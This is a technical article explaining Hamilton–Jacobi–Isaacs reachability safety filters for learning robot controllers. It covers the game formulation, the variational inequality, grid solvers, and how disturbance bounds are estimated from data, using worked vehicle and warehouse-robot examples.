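# Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs safety filters for learning controllers

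## What the safety filter does and where it came from

A Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs safety filter is a program that checks the actions a learning controller proposes, many times a second, before they reach the machine. It passes each action on while the machine could still recover from a mistake, and substitutes its own when recovery is about to become impossible. Engineers compute this limit in advance by solving a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, which represents everything unpredictable, such as wind, loose ground and errors in the model. The filter is named after the partial differential equation that describes the game's solution. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs arrived at this equation by extending the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of classical mechanics to two-player games.

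### Controllers that learn by trial

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that sums up its present condition. For a vehicle closing on a wall, two numbers will do: the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, usually a differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u, d),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control (the action the controller chooses, within the limits of the hardware) and d is the disturbance (whatever else pushes on the system). Suppose that the vehicle's controller can command any acceleration up to 5 m/s² towards the wall or away from it, and that slopes and gravel can add or subtract up to 1 m/s². Its dynamics are then ṗ = −v and v̇ = u + d. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

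In reinforcement learning, a controller learns its policy by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward it expects, usually giving later rewards less weight. To find out which actions earn the most reward, it has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad action in a simulator only means a restart, but on a real machine it may wreck the machine or injure someone nearby. Even a policy that will eventually perform very well may be dangerous early in training. Gillula and Tomlin (2012) wrote in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* that roboticists had seldom used reinforcement learning on hardware because spurious training data could lead a robot to take a catastrophic action.

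A large negative reward for crashing takes effect late, because the learner discovers what leads to a crash mostly by crashing. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety requirement. The weakest only encourages the system to respect its constraints, through a penalty or a limit on expected violations. The next requires the system to respect them with a stated probability, and the strongest requires it to respect them at every moment. A safety filter is meant to meet the strongest requirement, both during and after training.

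### Failures that nobody can avert

The simplest supervisor would keep a list of forbidden states, called the failure set, and veto any action that leads directly into one. This is nearly useless for anything with momentum. A vehicle that brakes at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so at 10 m/s with full braking of 5 m/s² it needs 10 m. If it is heading for a wall 8 m away, it is not yet in a forbidden state, but every action open to the controller ends in a collision. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that satisfying the constraints at one instant does not guarantee satisfying them later, because from some permitted states no input can prevent a violation.

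Stopping is also not always the right evasive action. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. The car must not be in the intersection when the light turns red. Depending on speed, distance and time remaining, the driver may have to brake hard or accelerate hard, or it may already be too late for either. A usable filter must therefore identify both the last recoverable states and the action to take in them.

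Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish the actual unsafe set from the effective one. In their aviation example, the actual unsafe set contains the states in which two aircraft are less than five miles apart, the minimum separation American regulators require. The larger effective unsafe set includes every state from which one aircraft could force a loss of separation whatever the other did. Its size depends on how the system moves. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe states of a small car on a race track and found that the region of safe positions shrinks inwards from the track's edges as speed rises, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

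### The rule

The safety value function V(x) turns this into a number. Let the margin function l(x) measure how far a state is from failure, with negative values inside the failure set; for the vehicle, l is just the distance p. Then V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the controller does its best and the disturbance, within its assumed bound, does its worst. States with V(x) of zero or more make up the safe set. The equation that yields V is a matter of its own, but for the vehicle ordinary arithmetic is enough. The worst disturbance weakens the brakes from 5 to 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs v²/8 metres to stop, and while it is moving towards the wall

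V(p, v) = p − v²/8.

At 8 m and 10 m/s this gives −4.5, which means that under the worst disturbance the vehicle would need 4.5 m more than it has.

The filter lets the task policy, the learner that pursues the reward, do as it likes while V is above zero, and hands control to the fallback policy when V reaches zero. If π_task(x) is the learner's action at state x and π_safe(x) the fallback action, the machine receives

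u = π_task(x) if V(x) > 0, and u = π_safe(x) otherwise.

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) makes clear how permissive the rule is. While V is above zero, the controller may use any action the hardware can perform. It can have this freedom because the state cannot jump in continuous time, so the vehicle cannot leave the safe set without V first reaching zero. At zero, the fallback policy takes over with an action that, by construction, keeps V from falling further under any disturbance within the bound.

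Suppose that an untrained learner starts from rest 22.5 m from the wall and accelerates fully on level ground. After 10 m, the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, the wall is 12.5 m away, and V is zero, so the filter brakes. If the worst disturbance begins now and persists, the vehicle stops just as it touches the wall. If the ground stays level and the fallback policy keeps control, it stops 2.5 m short. Under the bare rule, however, braking on level ground immediately raises V above zero, so the learner regains control and accelerates again. Engineers call the resulting rapid alternation between the two policies chattering. Real controllers also act at intervals rather than continuously, so designers usually have the filter take over when V is still slightly above zero.

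The rule doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the argument holds even if the learner is a neural network with random weights. Wang and colleagues divide safety filters into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a scheme for intervening. Here the function V provides both the monitor, through its sign, and the fallback, which is the action that does best by V against the worst disturbance. In their discrete-time version, the monitor computes the next state the proposed action would lead to and rejects the action only if V is negative there. A learner that is already braking hard enough at the edge of the safe set therefore keeps control.

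### What "least-restrictive" claims

Control theorists call this filter least-restrictive, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the state out of the safe set. From any state with V below zero, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does, so the filter can't wait any longer without losing its safety guarantee. If it intervened earlier, it would block actions it could have allowed.

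All of that holds relative to the assumed disturbance bound. If the designers had assumed no disturbance, the vehicle's filter would take over 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. With their bound of 1 m/s² it takes over at 12.5 m, and with a bound of 2.5 m/s² it would take over at 20 m. Each filter is the least restrictive for its own bound, but the last leaves the learner much less road to learn on. Akametalu makes the same point with air resistance: if the filter assumes far more of it than the vehicle meets, it may brake unnecessarily. A bound that is too small is more dangerous. If the ground can reduce braking by 2 m/s², a filter built for 1 m/s² still takes over at 12.5 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 5 m/s even though the filter worked as designed.

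The model matters in the same way. If the brakes take a fifth of a second to engage and the vehicle's equations omit that delay, the vehicle travels about 2 m at that speed before it starts to slow. The accuracy of V also matters, and for most systems V comes from a numerical approximation. If the computed value is 2 m too high, the filter doesn't brake until the vehicle is 10.5 m away, and the worst disturbance the designers allowed for makes it hit the wall at 4 m/s. If the value is 2 m too low, the filter only brakes 2 m earlier than necessary. The filter also needs to be given the state, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a filter needs besides a correct calculation. Brunke and colleagues say that guarantees in safe learning can only come from the assumptions built into the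 problem. A least-restrictive filter depends especially heavily on those assumptions because it keeps no safety margin.

The phrase limits the states in which the filter intervenes, but not how abruptly or how often it does so. Akametalu and colleagues complained that a learner without information about where the safe set ends may keep trying to leave it, and that learning may then become extremely slow because the filter so often overrides the learner's actions.

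### From games to learning robots

The mathematics is older than its use on learning controllers. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which draws on control engineering for its account of safety, traces the underlying game theory to Isaacs's work of 1954. Around the turn of the century, control theorists applied it to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, as when an aircraft switches from level flight to a turn. *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems* (Lygeros et al., 1999) set out a way to find the whole class of least restrictive controllers that meet the most important objective, safety, so that a designer could then pursue performance within that class. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) extended this work. The approach already put safety before performance, as the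 filter does, but an engineer would still design the performance controller.

Gillula and Tomlin wrapped a reinforcement learner inside a controller based on reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can be driven into or kept out of. They called the method Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability. Gillula (2013) demonstrated it in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, first on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction, and then on a real quadrotor helicopter. The quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in its camera's view at all times while it learned a model of how the vehicle moved. Failure meant losing sight of the vehicle, and the uncertainty was in the vehicle's motion, which was unknown but bounded.

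The 2012 paper added a scheme that re-estimates the disturbance from data during operation and recomputes the safe set to match. Gillula and Tomlin used it to have a quadrotor learn an altitude controller in flight, and they report that the result outperformed their hand-tuned controller while the aircraft stayed safe. The experiment showed that the arrangement could work on hardware, but holding altitude involves few state variables, so it left open how far the arrangement would scale. The same takeover rule still appears in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which uses a learned approximation of V for a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers.

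Two other families of safety filter do a similar job. The first uses a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative on some safe set. The controller can always find an action that keeps h from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. The filter applies the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal, so it corrects gradually, whereas the least-restrictive rule switches. However, there is no general recipe for finding h, and the set it certifies is often smaller than the largest possible one. The second family, predictive safety filters, searches at each step for a short backup plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a small region already known to be safe. It alters the proposal only if no such plan exists. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to cars at the limits of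 their handling. This method needs no large safe set computed beforehand, but it moves the heavy computation from the design stage to run time. Schoellig and colleagues observe that the Hamilton–Jacobi method needs little computation at run time and comes close to the largest safe set, but requires a calculation over the whole state space before the machine moves.

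## Posing and solving the safety game

The designer of a filter has to supply the dynamics, a margin function, the set of actions the hardware can perform and the set of disturbances the guarantee is to cover. Together, these determine the safety value function V. Finding V takes a computer for most systems, but the case of a small warehouse robot approaching a wall can be solved by hand, so it is a useful check on the general equation.

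### Setting up the game

The robot's state consists of its distance p to the wall and its closing speed, for which the letter w avoids confusion with V. Its motors can accelerate it by up to 2 m/s² towards the wall or away from it, and slopes and slipping wheels can add or subtract up to 0.5 m/s². Its dynamics have the same form as those of the vehicle in the previous section:

ṗ = −w and ẇ = u + d, with |u| ≤ 2 and |d| ≤ 0.5.

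The theory requires that a small change in the state change the rate of change f by at most a proportional amount, so that each pair of control and disturbance signals produces exactly one trajectory. The system should also have as few state variables as possible, because the computation needed for a solution grows steeply with their number. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) used three variables to describe two aircraft flying at the same altitude, rather than the six needed to give both positions and headings. Three are enough because a collision depends only on the aircraft's relative position and the angle between their headings.

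The margin function is again the distance to the wall, l(p, w) = p. Designers usually take the signed distance to the failure set, which is negative inside the set. With several obstacles they take the smallest of the distances. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated blimp flying among spheres. Another continuous function with the same sign everywhere would give the same safe set, though V would take different values inside it. The margin function turns a yes-or-no question (will the robot hit the wall?) into a question of amount (how close will it come?), or, in the terms of differential games, a game of kind into a game of degree. Bansal and colleagues describe this step as the essence of the method, because a differential equation can describe a quantity that varies smoothly with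 the state.

Both input sets have to be closed and bounded. The control set should contain only what the actuators can deliver, because overstating the available braking raises V and makes the filter intervene later. The disturbance bound is harder to choose, and the value used here, 0.5 m/s², is an assumption.

Over a period from the present time t to a final time T, the score of a trajectory is its smallest margin,

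J = min l(x(τ)) over all τ from t to T.

The controller tries to make J large, and the opponent tries to make it small.

### Who knows what, and when

The outcome of the game may depend on which side has to commit first, so assuming that both sides play optimally doesn't fully define it. Mitchell and colleagues compare several arrangements. If both sides fix their entire signals in advance, the game no longer resembles a real controller, which measures the state as it runs. If the opponent knows everything the controller will do later, the game is too pessimistic. Letting both sides act on the current state would describe real controllers best, but that version is hard to express as a differential equation. They settled on non-anticipative strategies, which are now standard in the field.

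A strategy δ is a rule that assigns a disturbance signal to every possible control signal. It is non-anticipative if, whenever two control signals agree up to some moment, the disturbances δ assigns to them also agree up to that moment. The opponent may thus respond to what the controller has done and is doing now, but not to what it will do next. The value function is

V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), of min l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T,

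where u(·) stands for a whole control signal. The symbols inf and sup mean the smallest and largest values, or the limits approached where no smallest or largest value exists.

The game lets the disturbance respond to the control, although a real disturbance such as wind does not respond to motor commands. Bansal and colleagues justify this by noting that one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the control actually chosen, and the guarantee has to hold for that one too. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the value under non-anticipative strategies is never higher than it would be if both sides acted on the current state, so the opponent's advantage can't make the computed unsafe set too small. It may well make the set too large. For instance, if the designer treats an unknown payload as a disturbance, the opponent may change the payload's mass from one instant to the next,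 and the filter then guards against changes in mass that cannot happen.

Within a single instant, the advantage consists in seeing u before choosing d. It is worth nothing if

max over u, min over d, of λ·f(x, u, d) = min over d, max over u, of λ·f(x, u, d)

for every state x and every vector λ. This is the Isaacs condition. It holds whenever control and disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms that add up, as they do for the robot, because neither side's best choice then depends on what the other is doing. It can fail when the two interact. Imagine a boat whose rudder has only the positions +1 and −1, with a faulty linkage that may reverse the rudder's effect at any moment. The boat drifts sideways at the rate u·d, where d is also +1 or −1. If the fault can respond to the rudder, the product is always −1, and if the helmsman can respond to the fault, it is always +1. The left-hand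 side of the condition never exceeds the right-hand side, so a designer who computes with the left-hand side is on the cautious side even when the order matters.

### Deriving the equation

The smallest margin over the whole period is either the smallest margin over the next h seconds or the smallest margin after that, whichever is less. What happens after those h seconds depends only on the state the system has reached by then. This observation, the principle of dynamic programming, gives

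V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), of min{ smallest l from t to t + h, V(x(t + h), t + h) }.

Now let h be very short. The smallest margin over those h seconds is then practically l(x), and the state moves by about h·f(x, u, d). If V is smooth, its value at the new state and time is approximately

V(x, t) + h·[∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d)],

where ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and the gradient ∇V lists the rates at which it changes with each state variable. Putting this into the previous line and subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves the minimum of two terms, l − V and h times a bracket, equal to zero. Since h is positive, it has no bearing on whether that minimum is zero, so it can go. The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality,

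min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

in which

H(x, λ) = max over u, min over d, of λ·f(x, u, d)

is the Hamiltonian, the best rate of increase that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. Despite its equals sign, the formula amounts to two inequalities: neither term may be negative, and at least one of them must be zero. Where V is less than l, the closest approach to failure still lies ahead, and V stays constant while both sides play optimally. Where V equals l, the system is at its closest approach now.

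Mitchell and colleagues arrived at an equivalent equation by a different route, which explains why a safety game needs more than the classical theory. That theory could already handle games scored at the final instant. But scored in this way, a vehicle could drive into a post, come out on the other side before time ran out, and count as safe. They gave the opponent an additional input, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics and can bring the system to a halt. An opponent who freezes the vehicle inside the post preserves the collision until the final instant. A frozen trajectory visits no state that the original would not have visited, so the extra power creates no collisions of its own. Freezing pays exactly when H is positive, and the equation becomes

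∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H(x, ∇V) } = 0.

A longer period can only lower the smallest margin or leave it alone. If V stops changing as the period grows, the time derivative vanishes and the filter can use a function of the state alone, which satisfies

min{ l(x) − V(x), H(x, ∇V) } = 0.

However, this steady version does not determine V uniquely. Any constant below the lowest value of l also satisfies it, and with a negative constant, every state would count as unsafe. Finding V requires starting with V = l at the final time and working backwards.

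### Solving it for the robot

The braking arithmetic is the same as for the vehicle. Against the worst disturbance the robot brakes at a net 1.5 m/s² and stops after w/1.5 seconds and w²/3 metres, so

V(p, w) = p − w²/3 when w > 0, and V(p, w) = p when w ≤ 0.

The second case holds because a robot that is stationary or moving away can always stay at least as far from the wall as it is now. At 3 m/s the robot needs 2 seconds and 3 m to stop, so it is in the safe set only if the wall is at least 3 m away.

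The steady equation should confirm this formula. For w > 0, the gradient of V is (1, −2w/3), and

∇V·f = −w − (2w/3)(u + d).

The controller maximizes this with u = −2, which contributes 4w/3, and the opponent minimizes it with d = 0.5, which contributes −w/3. Then H = −w + 4w/3 − w/3 = 0. Since l − V = w²/3 is positive, the minimum of H and l − V is zero, as required. For w ≤ 0, V equals l and the gradient is (1, 0), so H = −w ≥ 0. Since l − V = 0, the minimum is again zero.

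With only s seconds left to play, a robot too fast to stop in that time has the value

V = p − ws + 0.75s²,

which is simply its distance from the wall at the end of the period. This formula applies as long as s is less than w/1.5; after that V no longer changes. A designer who stops the calculation too early therefore gets an optimistic answer. With a period of 1 second, the calculation declares 2.25 m sufficient at 3 m/s, and a robot that starts braking there hits the wall at 1.5 m/s under the worst disturbance. The period has to cover the longest evasive manoeuvre in the range of states the filter will meet. No period is long enough if the disturbance can overpower the brakes, because V then keeps falling until the safe set is empty.

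The robot has only one obstacle to avoid. With several, the designer has to merge them into one margin function before solving the game. Computing a value function for each obstacle and taking the smallest value at every state can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, a car heading for the narrow gap between two posts may be able to miss either post by steering away from it, but be unable to miss both. The two separate values are positive, so their minimum is too, but the value of the combined game is negative. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the rules for combining the scores of several tasks do not carry over to their value functions.

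### Kinks and the right kind of solution

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient everywhere, but often it does not. When a car heads straight for a single post, it can swerve to either side, and V is the larger of the two margins it could achieve. The two margins are equal on the centre line, but away from it swerving towards the nearer side is better, so the slope of V changes abruptly as the car's position crosses the line. Mitchell and colleagues note that such kinks can develop even when the dynamics and the margin function are smooth.

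Requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists allows false solutions. For example, suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s in a corridor 2 m wide, and let τ(y) be the time it needs to reach the nearer wall from position y. This function satisfies |τ′| = 1 between the walls and is zero at both of them. The correct solution rises to a single peak of 1 second in the middle, but any zigzag with slopes of +1 and −1 that starts and ends at zero also satisfies the equation everywhere except at its corners.

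A viscosity solution has to pass a further test at the corners. Write the equation as F = 0, here with F = |τ′| − 1, and take any smooth function that touches the candidate solution at one point and otherwise lies above it nearby. With that function's slope, F must be zero or less at the point of contact. For a smooth function that touches from below, F must be zero or more. At the single peak in the corridor, functions touching from above have slopes between −1 and +1 and pass, and no smooth function can touch the peak from below. In the valley of a zigzag, a flat function touches from below and gives F = −1, so the zigzag fails. For the safety game, F is minus the minimum in the variational inequality, and the valley in V on the car's centre line passes. (The name comes from an older construction that adds a small smoothing term, resembling friction in a fluid, and lets it shrink to zero.)

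Hirsch and colleagues prove that V passes this test and is the only function that does so with the right values at the final time. They use a comparison principle. If one function passes the test from above and is no higher than the prescribed values at the final time, and another passes it from below and is no lower than those values, then the first is nowhere above the second. Any two solutions meet both sets of conditions, so neither can be above the other anywhere, and they must be equal. The result also covers obstacles that move in a known way, and it requires only that the margin function be continuous. An algorithm that converges to the viscosity solution therefore converges to the value of the game.

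### The fallback policy

The gradient of V also supplies the safe action. At each state, the fallback policy picks the control with the best guaranteed rate of change of V:

π_safe(x) = the u that maximises, over the control set, min over d of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d).

Borquez and colleagues use this formula with the value function that no longer depends on time. It works because neither term in the minimum of the steady equation can be negative, so H is nonnegative everywhere. The maximising control therefore keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound, at least wherever the gradient exists.

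For the closing robot, u appears in ∇V·f with the coefficient −2w/3. This is negative, so the best choice is the most negative one available, and the formula returns full braking at every closing speed. When the robot is moving away from the wall the coefficient is zero. Every action then attains the maximum, the formula has no preference, and the designer has to decide what the robot should do. (It hardly matters, as the filter would not normally intervene there unless the wall were almost touching.)

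In many machines the control enters the dynamics linearly, and the policy then drives the actuator to one of its limits. Borquez and colleagues saw this in a simulated rocket landing, where the corresponding controller, built to reach a landing pad rather than avoid an obstacle, used only the maximum thrust available in each direction. At a kink the preferred limit may switch, which contributes to chattering.

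### What the sign of V proves

The filter relies on the sign of V, so it needs a theorem linking that sign to the outcome of the game. When V is positive or negative, the link follows almost immediately from the definition of V. The case V = 0 is harder because there may be no strategy that attains the inf or sup.

Mitchell and colleagues published a theorem that the opponent can force a failure from every state with V = 0. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. In it, a point moves upwards at constant speed while its sideways velocity is u + d. The controller may choose any u between −1 and +1, but the opponent can only set d to −1 or +1. The failure set is a single point directly above the start.

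By switching between −1 and +1 fast enough, the opponent can bring the moving point arbitrarily close to the failure point, so V = 0, but it can never make the two meet. The controller begins with u = 0. Since d is never zero, the moving point must at some moment be off the centre line, say to the right. From then on the controller pushes right with u = +1. The opponent's best reply, d = −1, only cancels that push, so the moving point never gets back to the centre line. If the opponent could choose any value between −1 and +1, it would cancel the control exactly from the start, and the moving point would hit the failure point.

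The missing condition is that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds automatically if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its allowed values form a convex set, such as the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 for the robot. Hirsch and colleagues also require the failure set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, so a touch counts as a collision. Under both conditions, the controller can win exactly where V is greater than zero, and the opponent can win exactly where V is zero or less.

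They found a related mistake in work on reaching goals, including a theorem that Fisac, another co-author, had published with colleagues in 2015. In these problems, the goal region has to exclude its boundary. If the goal is a single point, the opponent can watch which way the controller first moves and push it permanently off course, even from states where V = 0.

The boundary V = 0 is usually infinitely thin, and Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about it immediately, but it does affect what a designer may claim. Counting V = 0 as safe assumes that just touching the limit is harmless. This is correct for the robot, because full braking from V = 0 brings it to rest against the wall at worst. For a system with no known explicit solution, the theory supports the claim of safety only where V is strictly positive. A filter that takes over slightly before V reaches zero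 does not rely on the boundary being safe.

### Solving on a grid

Where V has no formula, the traditional solver covers the relevant part of the state space with a regular grid and stores one number at each grid point. At the start that number is l. The solver then estimates the gradient at every point from the values at neighbouring points, evaluates H, and steps backwards in time by a small amount Δt:

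new V = min{ l, V + Δt·H }.

For the robot, the first step subtracts w·Δt from V wherever the robot is getting closer. Wherever it is moving away, V would rise above l, but the minimum caps it at l. The solver repeats the step until the values stop changing. Within each step, it finds the best u and the worst d for a fixed state and gradient, which for many systems only requires checking the sign of a coefficient. Once the table is finished, the filter only needs to interpolate between its values.

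A crude version of this scheme produces spurious ripples near kinks. Mitchell and colleagues used an approximation of H that adds a little smoothing for stability, together with gradient estimates that give little weight to differences taken across a kink. To measure the accuracy, they solved the game of two identical cars, in which a pursuer tries to come within a set distance of an evader that moves and turns equally fast. This game has three state variables and a known exact solution. On about 240,000 points of the exact boundary, the largest error was roughly the width of one grid cell, and the average error was less than 3 per cent of that width. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) had already tested the method on two- and three-dimensional problems chosen for their sharp edges.

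Mitchell and colleagues also tested the sets on real flight data from the air traffic control centre responsible for northern California and Nevada. They checked about 1,600 cases for pairs of aircraft in which one had entered the other's unsafe set. They report that the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This is good evidence that a simple three-variable model can be useful, though the task was to warn a human controller, not to fly the aircraft.

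A small average error does not guarantee safety. The solver is designed to give the most accurate answer, and its errors can have either sign, so the computed V may be slightly too high in some places. In a blimp simulation by Borquez and colleagues, the finite grid and time step made the least-restrictive filter switch slightly late, and the blimp clipped the obstacles slightly. Methods from viability theory, a neighbouring field, can ensure that the error is on the cautious side, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these methods locate the boundary only to within a grid cell.

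The blimp example also gives an idea of the computation required. The blimp's state consists of three position coordinates and a heading. It flies at 2 m/s horizontally, can climb or descend at up to 1 m/s and turn at up to π radians per second, and faces a horizontal wind of up to 0.5 m/s. For a space of 10 by 10 by 5 m, Borquez and colleagues used a grid of 81 × 81 × 41 × 21 points, or about 5.6 million. If the grid covers exactly this space, neighbouring points are 12.5 cm apart along each position axis, and the headings are about 17 degrees apart. V converged after half a second of simulated time, in which the blimp can turn up to 90 degrees.

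Stored at eight bytes per value, that table takes up about 45 megabytes, which any small computer can hold. Adding two more state variables, such as forward speed and climb rate, with 81 points each would multiply its size by 6,561, to nearly 300 gigabytes. A quadrotor model with twelve state variables and only 50 points for each would need more than 10²⁰ values. Refining the grid also adds computation. Halving the spacing in four dimensions multiplies the number of points by sixteen, and the solver generally has to take smaller time steps.

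In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, and described four or five as slow but feasible. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) give six dimensions as the practical record for grid methods. Nearly two decades of faster computers had added about one dimension, as expected when computation grows exponentially with dimension.

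Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a system into parts and solve several small games instead of one large one, and others that compute V at a single state without a grid if the dynamics are linear. Both depend on structure that the system may not have. For their rocket, which has six state variables, Borquez and colleagues avoided a grid by training a neural network to satisfy the variational inequality.

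## Choosing the disturbance bound and revising it from data

The warehouse robot's safety value function depends on an assumed bound of 0.5 m/s² on the disturbance from slopes and slipping wheels, which nobody has measured. If the assumed bound is D, the robot brakes at 2 − D against the worst disturbance, so it needs w²/(2(2 − D)) metres to stop from closing speed w. At 3 m/s, the stopping distance is 2.25 m with no disturbance, 3 m with a bound of 0.5, 4.5 m with a bound of 1, and 9 m with a bound of 1.5. In a small warehouse, needing 9 m to stop would keep the robot from ever reaching 3 m/s.

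A bound that is too small can cause a crash, as it did for the vehicle earlier. If the real disturbance reaches 1 m/s² but the filter's bound is 0.5 m/s², the vehicle starts braking 3 m from the wall and hits it at about 1.7 m/s. More generally, if the disturbance d exceeds the bound D, the vehicle hits the wall at w·√((d − D)/(2 − D)), where w is its approach speed. Because of the square root, even a slight underestimate matters. A disturbance of 0.6 m/s², only 0.1 above the bound, causes a collision at nearly 0.8 m/s, about a quarter of the approach speed.

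The bound also has to cover whatever the designer's model leaves out. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) model a quadrotor's vertical flight as a point mass moved by a single thrust command. Their disturbance term represents every force this model omits. No data sheet lists this quantity, so they estimate it in flight.

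### Letting the bound vary with the state

A single figure for the whole state space has to be as large as the worst disturbance anywhere in it. Imagine that the warehouse floor has a ramp in the last metre before the wall, where the disturbance can reach 1 m/s², and that it never exceeds 0.5 elsewhere. With a uniform bound of 1, the robot needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s. With a bound that follows the floor, it only has to be down to 1.4 m/s at the foot of the ramp. Slowing to that speed takes 2.3 m, so 3.3 m is enough in all. (The theory requires the bound to change gradually with the state, not in a jump, which would alter the figure slightly.)

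Gillula and Tomlin's 2012 scheme, an iterated version of Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, uses data to update its model of the worst disturbance at each state. The model can be parametric or nonparametric. Each update gives the learner more freedom where the system behaves predictably.

Akametalu and colleagues objected that the scheme had no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise, or states between and beyond those the machine had visited. They also criticised the assumption that each new safe set would be a cautious underestimate of the true one, because estimates from real data often violate it. Their own method quantifies the uncertainty in its disturbance estimate and keeps checking that estimate during operation. Fisac and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, developed this method into a general framework.

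The framework starts with a deliberately wide bound and the value function V computed from it. The machine records the disturbance at each state it visits. A statistical model uses these records to set a new bound for every state, and the solver recomputes V and the fallback policy. Between these updates, a faster check compares fresh measurements with the current bound and switches to the fallback policy if the measurements are inconsistent with that bound.

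Revising the bound from data assumes that the disturbance is a fixed but unknown function of the state, d(x). The robot must meet the same push whenever it returns to the same place at the same speed, or past measurements could not be used to predict the disturbance there. For conditions that drift slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the statistical model, so that older measurements have less influence.

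### Turning measurements into a bound

The disturbance is the measured acceleration minus the commanded acceleration. If the robot commands full braking at −2 m/s² and measures −1.7 m/s², the disturbance at that state is 0.3 m/s² towards the wall.

A Gaussian process extends such readings to other states. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the value at any one state follows a bell curve, and values at neighbouring states tend to be similar. Fisac and colleagues use a covariance of

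k = σ² exp(−r²/2)

between two states, where σ is the spread expected before any data arrive and r is the distance between the states, measured in characteristic lengths. They fit σ and these lengths to the data. After a single reading y, the estimated disturbance at another state has

mean = k·y/(σ² + σₙ²) and variance = σ² − k²/(σ² + σₙ²),

where σₙ is the measurement noise. With more readings, the same formulas hold with matrices in place of the single numbers.

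With σ = 0.5 m/s², σₙ = 0.1 and the robot's one reading of 0.3, the mean at the state where the robot took the reading is 0.29 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. The interval that contains the disturbance with 95 per cent probability extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 0.10 to 0.48. Two characteristic lengths away, the reading has hardly any influence, so the interval, and with it the robot's disturbance bound, is much wider, from −0.93 to 1.01.

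The solver then solves the safety game with this interval as the disturbance set at each grid point. If the disturbance has several components, such as wind along three axes, Fisac and colleagues treat them as independent and use the box formed by their intervals. Each interval must then be wider, since a 95 per cent chance of covering all three components requires about a 98.3 per cent chance of covering each one.

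### Where probability enters the guarantee

The Gaussian process gives a probability q that the interval at the current state contains the real disturbance. The game assumes the worst disturbance in that interval, so the fallback policy keeps V from falling under any disturbance within it. Under this policy, V therefore holds steady or rises at that moment with probability at least q. The actual probability is usually higher because some disturbances outside the interval are harmless, such as an unexpectedly strong push away from the wall.

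The 95 per cent level applies to one state at a time, but a braking manoeuvre passes through many. If it passed through 25 states with independent disturbances, all 25 intervals would be correct only about 28 per cent of the time. Disturbances at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the real figure should be much higher, but a designer cannot infer the probability of a collision-free run from the chosen percentage alone. The percentage is also reliable only if the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well. When the process is fitted to few readings, its parameters may be wrong and its intervals too narrow.

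Raising the probability towards 1 widens every interval, which may shrink the safe set to nothing. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the designer choose the probability and rely on the check during operation to catch bounds that turn out too tight.

### Retreating when the model fails

Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and the machine needs some protection while it operates under a bound that new measurements have put in doubt. Akametalu and colleagues showed that levels of V above zero can provide it. They proved that the bound only has to hold along one level V = α, with α zero or more, and can be wrong at other states. The state has to reach that level before it can drop below it. At that level the disturbance is within the bound, so the fallback policy keeps V from falling. Earlier safety arguments required the bound to hold everywhere, or at least along the whole edge of the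 safe set.

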